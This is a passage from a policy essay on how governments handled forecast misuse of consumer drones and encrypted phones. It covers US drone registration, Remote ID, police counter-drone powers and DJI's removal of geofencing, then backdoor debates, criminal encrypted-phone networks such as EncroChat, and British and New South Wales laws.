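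The exemption was reasonable for club members, who flew at known fields among experienced people. But less than a year later DJI, a Chinese company that went on to dominate the market, released its first Phantom quadcopter. Its customers could start flying without meeting a club member, and the law treated them as model flyers too. As Wilson's theory of regulation would predict, the exemption favoured an organised group over the unorganised people whom a hostile drone might harm. Legislators may have passed it because they had club members in mind, not because they ignored the danger.

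In December 2015 the FAA began to require owners of drones weighing more than 250 grams to register, pay five dollars and mark their aircraft with a number. John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, challenged the rule in court. The FAA argued that federal law had always required the registration of aircraft, and that it had only stopped exempting models. In *Taylor v. Huerta*, decided in May 2017, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument and struck down the rule as it applied to hobbyists. The judges found that it created new duties and penalties for people who had previously faced none, which made it the kind of rule about model aircraft that section 336 prohibited. They accepted that registration might improve safety to some degree, but said that only Congress could change the statute.

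Congress restored registration seven months later, in the defence authorisation act of December 2017. In October 2018 it repealed section 336 and gave the FAA wider power to regulate recreational flights.

The interruption in registration probably did little to help criminals. Registration helps police find the owner of a drone they have recovered, but somebody planning an attack could simply not register. Section 336 mattered more because it blocked stronger rules, notably Remote ID. Congress had told the FAA in 2016 to develop standards for identifying drones remotely, but the agency could not impose them on hobbyists while the exemption remained. It proposed a Remote ID rule at the end of 2019 and completed it in January 2021. A drone racer, Tyler Brennan, challenged the rule as an unreasonable search, and the same appeals court upheld it in 2022. Operators had to comply from September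 2023, but the FAA did not fully enforce the requirement until March 2024, almost eight years after the instruction from Congress.

Remote ID deals much better with careless pilots than with hostile ones. The FBI official Micheal Torphy told police chiefs in May 2026 that it would catch only the "careless and clueless", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026), which describes a PERF report from that September. He added that these made up about 99.5% of the people his agents encountered. Remote ID was therefore useful to police, even though it did not address the forecast that had worried them most. Ruling out careless pilots should also make a hostile flight easier to notice.

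### How local police got the power to act

Even a police officer who could see a hostile drone had few lawful ways to stop it. According to the Congressional Research Service, intercepting a drone's signals could breach federal surveillance laws, and jamming them or taking control of the drone could breach laws on communications and computer hacking. Destroying a drone could count as the crime of destroying an aircraft. Congress had written these laws for other purposes and had to create an exception before police could act without risk of breaking them.

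Congress gave the Justice and Homeland Security departments powers to act against drones in October 2018, in the same act that repealed section 336. State and local police did not get these powers. HSToday, reporting on PERF's 2020 study, noted that they could get federal help only if their governor asked. The study advised them to start acquiring drone detectors that they could lawfully use. Congress limited the federal powers to four years, then extended them several times, most recently to September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape*.

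There were serious reasons for caution, including the risk to aircraft. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the 2018 powers because they allowed officials to intercept communications and destroy private property without a warrant. Still, seven years was a long time to resolve such objections, especially since John Miller had asked in 2019 for a power limited in purpose and area. In November 2025, PERF (2025) said that local police still lacked explicit authority and that it expected an attack involving drones in the near future. The next month, the Fraternal Order of Police, the largest American police union, formally urged Congress to close the gap (Police1, *The next drone threat won't look like the last*).

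The SAFER SKIES Act became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. It gave state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies the power to detect drones and, where there is a credible threat, to disable or seize them. They could not use this power straight away because the act required federal training and detailed rules. The government published an interim rule on 6 July 2026. It was effective from 1 July, almost three weeks after the start of the football World Cup, for which many of the police had been preparing.

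Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains how the system works. Officers can qualify online to detect and track drones or warn their operators, but they must attend an FBI course in person before they may disrupt or seize a drone. An officer with only the online certificate may not do so even in an emergency. An agency must give 30 days' notice of an operation that may involve bringing down drones, submit a signed plan seven days ahead, and tell air traffic control within five minutes of activating its equipment. Anyone who knowingly skips such steps may be fined up to $100,000, although a first procedural violation brings no penalty if the agency reports it and has tried to comply.

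These conditions suit stadiums and scheduled parades. They also suit prisons, because a facility with continuing operations can get a standing plan approved for up to a year. They seem less likely to help a town whose police get a call about a suspicious drone over a crowded park, because officers there might have authority in principle but no plan under which to use it.

Training is the other constraint. The FBI's course lasts two weeks and takes at most 16 people. If classes ran back to back, about 416 officers would qualify a year, and training one for each of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies would take more than 40 years. Most agencies may never need one, and regional teams can share trained officers. Even so, a lack of means is likely to hold police back for years after they gained the authority.

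The scale of the problem depends on which flights are counted. The National Football League recorded about a dozen drone incursions in its 2017 season and 2,845 in 2023, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?*. Some of the rise must reflect better detection, because the league has required detection equipment at every stadium only since 2021. The 2025 season's total was again about 2,800, which suggests no great change since 2023. New York had roughly 23,000 illicit drone flights a month in the summer of 2025. As SmarterArticles points out, the city bans almost all take-offs and landings without a permit, so that figure can include innocent flights from private roofs.

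If Torphy's estimate applied to New York, about 115 of those 23,000 flights would involve someone who was more than careless. This very rough figure would include people with no violent purpose, but it shows why police found it hard to respond to a warning about attackers by counting drones.

The World Cup was the first large test of the new arrangements. *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026) reports that the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter restricted areas around the venues, and that agents seized more than 700. None of the seized drones was known to carry a weapon. DRONELIFE (2026) credits the security operation with keeping unauthorised flights from disrupting the matches, and asks how many of the pilots had simply ignored or misunderstood the restrictions. Federal agencies did much of the work, so the tournament is weaker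 evidence of what ordinary local police can now do.

### Geofencing, and why DJI removed it

The most direct safeguard was geofencing, software in the drone itself that stops it from flying into listed areas. DJI introduced it voluntarily in 2013, at first around airports. After one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, the company issued an update that blocked flights over central Washington. Two years later it added parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using its drones.

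In 2015 Senator Charles Schumer proposed making geofencing compulsory in the United States, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The country's most widespread technical safeguard against drone misuse therefore remained one company's choice. The company had the knowledge and means to apply geofencing, and could alter many drones after selling them, but no law required it to continue.

In January 2025 DJI replaced the geofencing barriers in its American software with warnings that a pilot could dismiss. DJI said that American law makes the operator responsible for a flight, that the FAA had never required manufacturers to install geofencing, and that Remote ID now gave the authorities another way to enforce the rules. It also said that lawful users, including emergency services, had lost time asking it to unlock areas. The company had made a similar change in Europe a year earlier, and said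 it had been planning the American one for some time.

The announcement came days after a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put a hole in its wing. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former policy head, called the decision a remarkable shift in safety strategy. He argued that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and that removing it would matter most for pilots who knew little about airspace restrictions.

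Schulman has the better argument on that point. DJI's warnings work only if pilots read and obey them, and the careless pilots Torphy described are the least likely to do so. A barrier stops those pilots even if they aren't paying attention. DJI's complaint about emergency services is a good reason to speed up unlocking for approved users, but a weaker one for removing the barrier for everyone.

It is much less clear that geofencing ever prevented deliberate attacks. A determined offender could avoid it by using a home-built drone or a brand without the feature. Its main security benefit was probably that police had fewer innocent incursions to sort through. Even this is uncertain, because the football league's totals for 2023, when DJI still had geofencing, and for 2025, after it had gone, are almost the same. But two seasons are weak evidence, particularly as DJI had let owners unlock many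 areas themselves and other companies also made drones.

DJI is a partial exception to the theory that makers will not pay to protect strangers, because it adopted a safeguard that no law required. But the safeguard was software, which costs little per drone, and in 2015 the company had reason to show legislators that regulation was unnecessary. It withdrew the safeguard when lawful customers were complaining and no American rule required it, as one would expect from the theory.

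### Europe's earlier rules

European governments regulated hobby drones in a more orderly way than the United States did, although not always sooner.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration for hobbyists | December 2015; struck down in May 2017 and restored that December | December 2020 | November 2019 |
| Remote ID | Required from September 2023, fully enforced from March 2024 | Required for most new standard models from January 2024 | Required for new standard models from January 2026, and for most others from 2028 |
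| Geofencing | No requirement | Most standard models must warn the pilot about restricted areas, but need not block the flight | No general requirement to block flights |
| Police powers against drones | Federal agencies from 2018, local police from December 2025 | Each member state decides | National powers to order a landing and search for drones from 2021 |

The European Union's product standards apply to drones that companies put on the market but exempt those that people build for their own use. The exemption protects a long-standing hobby, but it leaves the same gap that geofencing had in the United States. Warnings alone also do not stop a pilot who intends to break the rules.

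Britain published a strategy for countering drones in October 2019, ten months after the Gatwick closure. It prioritised the most harmful uses, including terrorism, smuggling into prisons and disrupting critical infrastructure, while trying to keep the benefits of lawful flying. Gatwick was a focusing event, but officials had already prepared some of the response and had been consulting on new police powers the summer before. Parliament passed the powers in 2021, and in January 2024 the government made it an offence to fly within 400 metres of closed prisons in England and Wales.

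Drone incidents at those British prisons nevertheless kept rising, which suggests that earlier authority would not have solved the American problem by itself. A prison also has to detect a small drone at night, stop it or intercept its cargo, and find a pilot who may be some distance away. Smugglers earn a good return on each successful flight and can afford to lose a drone. Better recording may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

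The European rules also did not prevent a wave of alarms in 2025. Eleven countries reported more than sixty sightings of unauthorised drones over civilian airports or military sites between September and November, according to INTERPOL's *Innovation*. Copenhagen's airport closed for several hours on 22 September. As at Gatwick, a sighting doesn't establish that a drone was present or who was flying it. The closures and financial losses occurred either way, and they show that authorities still needed reliable detection in addition to rules for lawful owners.

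### What the delay cost and who gained

Delay has so far led to less harm from attacks in the United States than the warnings might suggest. PERF acknowledges in its September 2026 report that the country has not had even the small drone attacks that have injured people elsewhere. The nearest case is the alleged plot against the White House event in June 2026, which the FBI says it disrupted. Ordinary investigation may therefore be a more important defence than equipment that brings down drones. *The White House drone plot is a warning law enforcement can't ignore* (Goldenberg, 2026) points to continuing gaps in training and detection. Those gaps matter even if investigation is the more important defence, because investigators cannot be expected to discover every lone attacker in advance.

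The delay did more visible damage in prisons, where smugglers kept flying drones while state officers waited for authority. It also left much to do in a hurry. Federal agencies allocated hundreds of millions of dollars for counter-drone equipment around the World Cup, FLYING Magazine reports. Not all of that money is a cost of the delay, since police would have needed equipment anyway, and some of what they might have bought in 2019 could be obsolete by now. PERF's director, Chuck Wexler, noted after visiting Ukraine that some drones now fly with little or no signal for police to intercept, so the systems police are buying now may soon be obsolete too.

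In return, hobbyists enjoyed several years of cheap and nearly unrestricted flying, and companies built an industry that INTERPOL values at $69 billion worldwide. Farmers, surveyors and the police themselves gained a useful tool. The federal government has restricted Chinese-made drones to try to end their dominance of the market, and *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch* (Diaz, 2026) describes the higher costs for police forces that depend on them. The government was thus willing to restrict sales for industrial and national security reasons, but it had been much slower to impose requirements on the product to protect third parties.

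A strict law in 2012 could have done more harm to lawful users than it prevented, but that does not justify every part of the delay. Congress could have let the FAA regulate ready-to-fly drones while leaving supervised clubs alone, and tried local police powers at a few prisons or stadiums soon after 2018. Both steps would have been modest and reversible.

The timing of the 2025 act also fits poorly with the theory of focusing events, because no drone had attacked an American crowd. But the war in Ukraine had shown what cheap drones could do, and in late 2024 thousands of people had reported mysterious lights over New Jersey, most of which officials attributed to ordinary aircraft and lawful drones. Sports leagues and police organisations were asking for action. Perhaps most importantly, the World Cup would open on 11 June 2026, which gave legislators the deadline that Miller's undated forecast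 had lacked. A scheduled event may partly substitute for a disaster in prompting legislation.

This explanation is plausible, but one case history can't establish it. The same act might have passed without the tournament, and nobody can observe what would have happened if New York's police had received their powers in 2019. Fewer smuggling flights would have been a measurable benefit, but the absence of an attack would not have shown that the powers helped, because no attack succeeded in the years without them either. Drones also attract study partly because the early warnings about them came true.

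The forecasts continue much as before. *FBI Warns Battlefield Drone Tactics Are Coming Home* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FBI's deputy director, Chris Raia, said battlefield-style drone attacks in America were "only a matter of time" and that his chief concern was a lone actor. Better evidence may come from the slow pace of training, because some state prisons will have certified staff long before others. Every agency that uses the new powers must report twice a year on all its counter-drone operations. If researchers also collect figures from prisons still waiting for certified staff, they could compare the two groups and find out whether authority and training reduce smuggling.

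## Encrypted phones and the conflict between two correct warnings

The term "encrypted phone" covers two products. Most people have an ordinary phone with an app such as WhatsApp or Signal, which uses end-to-end encryption so that only the sender and receiver can read a message. A dedicated encrypted phone is a modified handset sold with its own closed messaging service, often for thousands of pounds a year. Criminals use both, but billions of people use the ordinary apps lawfully, while police came to believe that almost all the customers of some dedicated networks were criminals.

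The objections to drone safeguards were mostly about cost, privacy and the risk to aircraft. Ordinary encryption raised a harder problem, because the safeguard police wanted would have made a different kind of misuse easier.

### What the police forecast

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each keep half of a copy of every chip's key, and police with legal authorisation could obtain both halves. Officials expected strong encryption to reach the public soon and criminals to use it to defeat wiretaps. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, told Congress in 1997 that it would let drug lords, spies, terrorists and violent gangs plan crimes with impunity. He identified the offenders, the method and a remedy, which made his warning more complete than most early warnings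 about drones.

Technology companies and civil liberties groups opposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the American government hold the keys. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that contained it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while disabling police access. The government abandoned the chip within a few years and lifted most export controls on encryption in 2000.

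The FBI later revived the argument under the name "going dark", meaning that investigators had the legal authority to read messages but not the technical ability. James Comey, then its director, began a public campaign about it in October 2014, soon after Apple announced that it could no longer unlock new iPhones for the police. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to help unlock a phone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case when an outside party found another way to unlock the phone.

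As police predicted, drug traffickers, terrorists and people who abuse children use encrypted messaging, and some investigations fail because of it. The scale of the problem is much less certain. The FBI said it could not open nearly 7,800 devices in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Investigators have also gained location records, cloud backups and other evidence that did not exist in 1993, so encryption has not left them with less information overall.

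### What the cryptographers forecast

Cryptographers made a competing forecast, that other people would exploit any access built for the police. Several of those who had argued this in 1997 joined *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), a paper by 15 computer scientists and security experts. They had three main technical objections:

- Modern messaging systems delete keys after use, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. Police access would generally require somebody to keep a key or a copy of the messages.
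- Access features make a system more complicated, and engineers find it harder to test for flaws.
- The keys or passwords that open everyone's messages would be in a few places, which would attract the most capable intruders.

They also asked which governments would get access. A company that could read messages for the American police would find it hard to refuse China or Russia.

In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders activated the police interception software in Vodafone's Greek network and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Like John Miller when he warned about drones, the cryptographers predicted that what had already happened abroad would happen in new places.

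The best-known American confirmation came in October 2024, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several phone companies and reached their wiretap systems. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires phone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied information about court-ordered surveillance. The hackers had also stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine affected companies.

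This was a serious loss, because a foreign intelligence service that knows whom the FBI is watching can warn its own agents. But it did not directly test police access to encrypted messages, because the 1994 law does not make phone companies decrypt messages when they don't hold the keys. A 2025 joint advisory from American and allied agencies described Chinese state hackers entering telecommunications networks through known flaws in ordinary equipment. Much of the damage could therefore have happened without any wiretap systems. The case does confirm the broader forecast that access built for police attracts intruders and that large companies cannot be relied on to keep them out.

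American officials changed their advice as a result. In December 2024 the cybersecurity agency told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. An FBI official also encouraged the public to use encryption, though the bureau still wanted it to be "responsibly managed", so that companies could answer warrants. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 law required phone companies to secure their networks against intruders. It rescinded the ruling that November, under new leadership and after the industry objected. Regulators had trouble keeping a safeguard against this misuse in place even after the forecast had come true.

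### Why preventing one misuse would enable the other

With end-to-end encryption, the keys that unlock a message exist only on the users' devices. To let police read messages, a company can keep a spare key, secretly add the police to a conversation, or have the phone inspect messages before it encrypts them. All three create a capability that somebody else could steal, misuse or demand, and it would work the same whether or not the person using it had a warrant.

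The earlier test, that a safeguard should prevent more harm than it costs, still applies, but the cost now includes the misuse that the safeguard makes possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that police access would prevent 200 million in harm a year and that one breach of the access system would cost 10 billion. Access is then worthwhile only if the annual chance of a breach is below 2%. If half the serious offenders moved to foreign software the police could not open, the benefit would fall to 100 million a year, and the chance of a breach would have to be below 1%.

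Nobody has reliable figures for these quantities. Police see the harm in their own cases, while a successful spy may never be discovered, so each side has better evidence for its own warning, and the two can reach opposite conclusions even when they agree on how the technology works.

The police can reasonably reply that society does not demand perfect security from banks or phone companies, and that nobody proposes to abolish wiretaps because of Salt Typhoon. Companies can already send new software to every phone, and they mostly manage to protect this powerful form of access. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation. This would leave the encryption itself intact and need no store of spare keys.

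Critics answered that the app would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation. It would also need a hidden function that an intruder or another government could use. Police are right that a small risk can be worth taking, but they have not shown that this risk would be small, and the Clipper chip and the wiretap systems are both evidence that it would not be. Exploiting flaws in one suspect's phone is less dangerous to everyone else, but it is slower and more expensive, and it gives the authorities a reason to leave flaws unrepaired.

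The British government has gone further than any other Western democracy in pressing for access. According to press reports, it secretly ordered Apple in early 2025 to provide access to cloud backups that Apple itself could not read. Apple withdrew that encryption from British customers and challenged the order before a tribunal. The American director of national intelligence said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October newspapers had reported a new order limited to British users. By then some British customers had lost protection against thieves and foreign hackers, whether or not the police ever gained access.

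The government also looked for access through phones that police had already seized. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list powers to extract online information after a device has been seized. This approach avoids altering the product for everyone, but it does not help when the police cannot unlock the phone.

In the European Union, the dispute has mainly concerned images of child sexual abuse. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan private messages. The European Parliament wanted to exempt end-to-end encrypted services, and in November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position, leaving the two sides to negotiate a final law. The Commission's 2025 plan for police access to data, which goes beyond child abuse cases, scheduled a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026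 and better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030.

Over three decades, governments have repeatedly accepted the police warning but have mostly not imposed the proposed safeguard, partly because companies with a great deal to lose resisted it politically. But this is also the best case so far for leaving a correctly forecast misuse unprevented, because independent experts identified a specific and serious harm from the safeguard, and a comparable harm later occurred.

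### The trade in dedicated phones

That defence is much weaker for dedicated encrypted phones. Phantom Secure, a company based near Vancouver, launched in 2008 and became one of the best-known sellers. It took BlackBerry handsets, removed ordinary functions and installed its own encrypted messaging. It charged roughly $2,000 to $3,000 for six months. Its chief executive, Vincent Ramos, advertised the phones as immune to wiretaps and legal requests for records.

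According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Phantom Secure routinely deleted evidence from devices that it knew the police had seized. One customer, Owen Hanson, used just six of its phones to organise shipments of more than a ton of cocaine. In March 2014, a news article reported that the company's phones had frustrated a murder investigation. Ramos welcomed the publicity, writing that the product had been "proven and effective for now over nine years". That would put its origins before 2008, although he was boasting and may have exaggerated.

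American agents arrested Ramos in March 2018, when at least 7,000 of the devices were in use. In May 2019 a court in San Diego sentenced him to nine years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $80 million. He was the first company head convicted in the United States of knowingly providing drug traffickers with encrypted communications.

Phantom Secure could operate for ten years mainly because selling privacy is lawful. Business executives, lawyers and journalists also have good reasons to want a phone whose messages outsiders cannot read. Prosecutors had to prove that Ramos meant to help criminals, not just that many of his customers were criminals. Ramos gave them some of their best evidence when he told undercover officers posing as drug traffickers that the company had made its phones for trafficking too. Investigators also needed help from other countries, because the company was in Canada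 and kept its servers abroad.

Car makers who neglected security were at worst careless about crime, but Phantom Secure and its resellers profited from it, so nobody who designed or sold its phones had a motive to prevent misuse. Only the police had one, and they lacked evidence of intent and could not read the messages.

Other companies competed for the same customers. EncroChat phones cost about £1,500 for a six-month contract, according to the Home Office's *Consultation document* (2023), and had around 10,000 users in Britain and 60,000 worldwide. If all the British users had paid for a full year, the network would have taken about £30 million from them. Income on that scale was a reason to risk occasional prosecution.

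| Network | Approximate scale | What police did | Early results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Secure | At least 7,000 devices in 2018 | Arrested the chief executive and closed the service in March 2018 | Nine-year sentence and $80 million forfeiture |
| EncroChat | 60,000 users | French-led investigators read messages for about two months in 2020 | More than 6,500 arrests worldwide by June 2023 |
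| Sky ECC | 170,000 users | Belgian, Dutch and French police read messages before raids in March 2021 | Mass arrests in Belgium and the Netherlands; American charges against the chief executive, who denied wrongdoing |
| An0m | 12,000 devices | The FBI secretly controlled the service until June 2021 | More than 800 arrests |
| Ghost | Several thousand users | An international operation ended in September 2024 | 51 arrests, most of them in Australia |
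| Matrix | 8,000 accounts | French and Dutch police read messages for three months before December 2024 | More than 2 million messages intercepted |

An0m grew out of the Phantom Secure case. When that network closed, a developer who was building a replacement offered it to the FBI in return for payment and the chance of a lighter sentence. The phones sent the FBI a copy of every message, and criminals recommended them to one another. The built-in police access worked, but it covered only about 12,000 devices, which police had aimed at suspected offenders, so it is weak evidence of whether a company could safely build the same function into a billion ordinary phones.

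### Britain's attempt to define the product

In January 2023 the British government tried to intervene before people used these phones to plan crimes, by targeting the phones' supply and possession. A Home Office document proposed new offences covering four kinds of article: "sophisticated encrypted communication devices", hidden compartments in vehicles, templates for 3D-printed gun parts, and pill presses.

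Under existing law, a seller's liability depended heavily on what the seller intended, believed or knew. One offence required proof that the seller intended to assist a crime, and another that the seller believed a crime would follow. A third had a lower threshold, but prosecutors had to prove a link to an organised crime group, and a supplier might deal with only one member and know nothing of the group. A seller could therefore avoid liability by not asking what customers planned to do.

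Possession was also difficult to prosecute. In one case the Crown Prosecution Service supplied, police investigating a plot to take more than £10 million in cash out of the country found an EncroChat phone belonging to a relative of one of the accused. Another defendant said he had been told to call that phone once he had boarded his flight with the cash. The relative had no lawful income that could have paid for the phone. But it automatically deleted its data before investigators could read any, and prosecutors judged they had too little evidence to charge the relative.

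The government offered two solutions. The first would make it an offence to supply a listed article if a reasonable person, knowing what the seller knew, would have suspected that somebody would use it in serious crime, even if the seller suspected nothing. This would make convictions easier, but criminals could design articles that fell outside the list. The second would be more flexible because it covered any article, but prosecutors would still face the old problem of proving that the seller suspected serious crime.

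The low threshold in the first option was fair only if the listed articles had few innocent uses. The Home Office justified it by saying the articles were "so closely associated with serious crime". The definition of an encrypted device therefore had to be narrow, but the officials' description was not narrow. They meant modified and bespoke devices that gave access to platforms like EncroChat, with technology developed to keep users anonymous and a user base "assessed to be almost certainly criminal". They said ordinary phones and messaging apps would be exempt.

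Neither a buyer nor an honest shopkeeper can inspect a network's user base, and police may learn who uses it only after they have broken into it. A new network has no users to assess, so the definition would be least useful when prevention would be easiest. Technical features don't show whether a phone is meant for criminals either, because a security company might disable functions on bank executives' phones in much the same way as Phantom Secure did on traffickers' phones.

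Small errors in a definition would also affect many people. If 50 million people in Britain used ordinary encrypted phones, a rule that mistakenly covered one in a thousand of them would affect 50,000 people, five times the number of British EncroChat users.

The consultation drew 57 responses, about half of them from organisations, including one from the National Police Chiefs' Council on behalf of 19 forces. Most respondents supported the proposals as a whole, but encrypted devices caused the most controversy, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on two legislative measures to improve the law enforcement response* (2023). A large majority of those who answered a question about their own lawful use said they had such a device, but many had misread the proposal and were thinking of WhatsApp or iMessage.

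These respondents' confusion was evidence about the proposal. If readers of a consultation document thought the proposal covered WhatsApp, some buyers and sellers would probably have misunderstood the law too, and some might have given up lawful security products to be safe.

The government also failed to get sales figures from businesses. It asked how many of the articles they sold and what those sales were worth, but no business answered either question. The Home Office's *New offences to criminalise the making, modification, supply, offer to supply* (2022), an impact assessment of the proposal, put the cost of the new offences at £85.3 million over ten years, mostly for police and prisons. It gave no figure for the benefits or for the cost to business, because the Home Office lacked the data. So nobody could show whether the safeguard would prevent more harm than it caused.

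In November 2023 the government dropped encrypted devices from the list "at this time" but kept the other three articles, which were easier to define. A pill press makes tablets regardless of who owns it, and an official can examine a digital file to see whether it is a template for a gun part. Some owners of both are innocent, but a court can identify the object before it considers why someone had it.

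The government put the offences in its Criminal Justice Bill, which fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. The next government revived them in the *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025* (2025), where section 52 creates the offence and section 53 defines the articles. The Home Office's June 2026 assessment of the act, *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025* (2026), lists pill presses and similar machines, vehicle compartments and gun templates, but not encrypted phones. The Home Secretary can amend the list, so a future government could add encrypted phones without a new act.

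The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, did not fill the gap either. The government's summary mentions bans on electronic devices used to steal vehicles and on "SIM farms", machines that hold many SIM cards and can send fraudulent messages in bulk. The bill also allowed ministers to specify further articles, but only those used for fraud by electronic communications, according to the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Here too, legislators found it easier to act against a product they could describe by its function. A SIM farm is a device that can use at least five SIM cards, which is easy to check.

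British ministers had more knowledge and a stronger motive than American legislators in the early debates about drones. They had learned about the harm in detail from EncroChat's messages. But they could not write a rule that separated the misused product from similar lawful ones, and neither a better forecast nor a focusing event would have solved that problem.

### The New South Wales ban

New South Wales did write such a rule. Its parliament passed the *Dedicated Encrypted Criminal Communication Device Prohibition Orders Act 2022* in October of that year, and it took effect on 1 February 2023. The act made it an offence to possess a "dedicated encrypted criminal communication device" when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the person has it for serious criminal activity. The maximum sentence is three years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone planned a particular crime.

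The definition in the NSW legislation has three conditions. The device must be designed or equipped to help suspected serious criminals communicate without detection. It must have modifications that block or replace normal features of the operating system and allow encryption. Its configuration must also specifically impede police access to its contents. A device is exempt if a reasonable person would think its security features had some other primary purpose.

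The second and third conditions describe the object, and an expert can test for them. The first condition and the exemption depend on criminal purpose. New South Wales therefore still faced the problem that stopped the British government, but divided it between a technical definition and the court's judgement, and accepted some uncertainty in borderline cases. The possession offence's link to serious crime further protects lawful owners, since a journalist with an unusual phone would not normally give police grounds for suspicion. However, the standard is reasonable suspicion of a criminal purpose, which is well short of proof.

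Police cannot always identify such a phone from the outside, so the law lets a magistrate order a suspect to help unlock it. A suspect who refuses faces up to five years in prison, compared with a maximum of three for possessing the phone.

A separate scheme applies to adults already convicted of a serious offence. If a magistrate finds that such a person is likely to use one of these phones to avoid detection, police may search the person and their home and vehicles without a further warrant for six months to two years. The person has no right to know about the application or to contest it beforehand. An independent commissioner may make submissions, and police must later report what they searched and found. In *NSW Police Gifted Draconian Search Powers Relating to Encrypted Devices*, Gregoire and Nedim (2022) described the bill as part of a continuing drive by the authorities to get around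 encryption.

The act requires ministers to review the offence and the search scheme. They had to begin as soon as practicable after 1 February 2025 and give parliament a report within the following year. They must assess whether the policy objectives remain valid and whether the law's terms are still appropriate. Those are weak tests of prevention, because a minister could answer yes to both without measuring whether fewer criminals used the phones. A better review would compare the number of devices in use, their price and the outcomes of searches before and after the ban.

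Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Offence of Possessing an Encrypted Device to Facilitate Criminal Activity* describes a July 2026 operation in which police arrested three men and accused them of belonging to a network that sold around 1,000 devices a year for an estimated $2 million. Police said they had identified more than 3,000 devices from the network and seized about 95.

If those allegations are correct, the network had been selling for about three years, most of the time since the ban began. The ban did not end the trade. It may have reduced it or raised prices, but there is no published count from before 2023 to compare against. The new offence gave police a charge to bring against the suspected sellers, who had phones in their possession. The suspects also faced older charges of participating in a criminal group and dealing in the proceeds of crime, so police might have been able to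 arrest them without the new offence.

### Did tolerating the networks help the police?

One argument against banning dedicated encrypted phones is that they bring criminals onto one network, where they write down what they would otherwise say in person. By 2023, EncroChat messages had led to 2,864 arrests in Britain and the seizure of £76 million in cash, 170 firearms and more than 18 tonnes of drugs. Police also said they had averted over 200 threats to people's lives. If a law had kept the 10,000 British users off the network, police might have achieved none of this.

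American authorities closed the Phantom Secure network and convicted its leader, but its customers moved to competitors. When European police instead infiltrated EncroChat and Sky ECC, they obtained evidence against those networks' customers.

But these successes do not show that toleration was a good policy. For years police could not read the messages, while customers used the phones to plan murders and import drugs. Police had not chosen to leave the networks alone while they prepared to infiltrate them. Phantom Secure operated for a decade, and nobody knows how many of its users' crimes a ban would have prevented. Counting only the arrests from networks that police broke selects on the outcome, since other networks may have closed or continued without anyone reading their messages.

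Arrests are also an imperfect measure of success. If new traffickers replace those in prison, seizures and convictions can rise while the supply of drugs stays the same. Defendants in several countries have also challenged how police obtained the messages, and the EU's highest court had to rule on EncroChat evidence in 2024, four years after the operation.

Police may also be able to infiltrate a network after its phones are banned. In New South Wales, they can prosecute possession and still try to read a network's messages. A ban conflicts with infiltration only if it drives customers away before police gain access, and the alleged sales of 1,000 devices a year suggest that many customers were willing to take the risk. A ban would also have helped in cases like that of the relative with the EncroChat phone, where police found the device but could not recover its contents.

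The argument for tolerating a network is strongest when police already have access to it, or are close to getting it, and can act on threats to life while they monitor messages. It is a weak reason to leave a network alone indefinitely in the hope that somebody will break into it. An intermediate policy would let police delay enforcement for a limited period, with a judge's approval and a duty to intervene when lives are at risk.

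Infiltration may also be getting less productive. Ghost and Matrix were much smaller than EncroChat and Sky ECC, and Europol described the market in 2024 as increasingly fragmented. Customers have learned that a service built for criminals is an attractive target, much as cryptographers warned that a single store of everyone's keys would be. Some now prefer ordinary encrypted apps, where they are among billions of lawful users and police cannot take over the network without exposing everyone else.

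## What courts decide when a maker knew its product could be misused

In the cost-sharing model, a court can make a safeguard worth buying by holding the company liable for more of the harm. American courts rarely do this just because the company knew about the misuse. Vincent Ramos of Phantom Secure went to prison because prosecutors could prove that he meant to help drug traffickers. Most makers of misused products have no such intent, so a victim who sues has to argue either that the company assisted the offender or that it designed the product carelessly. An earlier warning to the company supports the second argument much more than the first.

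### What a victim has to prove

Aiding and abetting means consciously taking part in someone else's wrongdoing and helping it succeed. A shopkeeper who sells crowbars has not aided a burglary just because he knows that a few customers are probably burglars, but he has if he advises a burglar on which crowbar will open a particular door.

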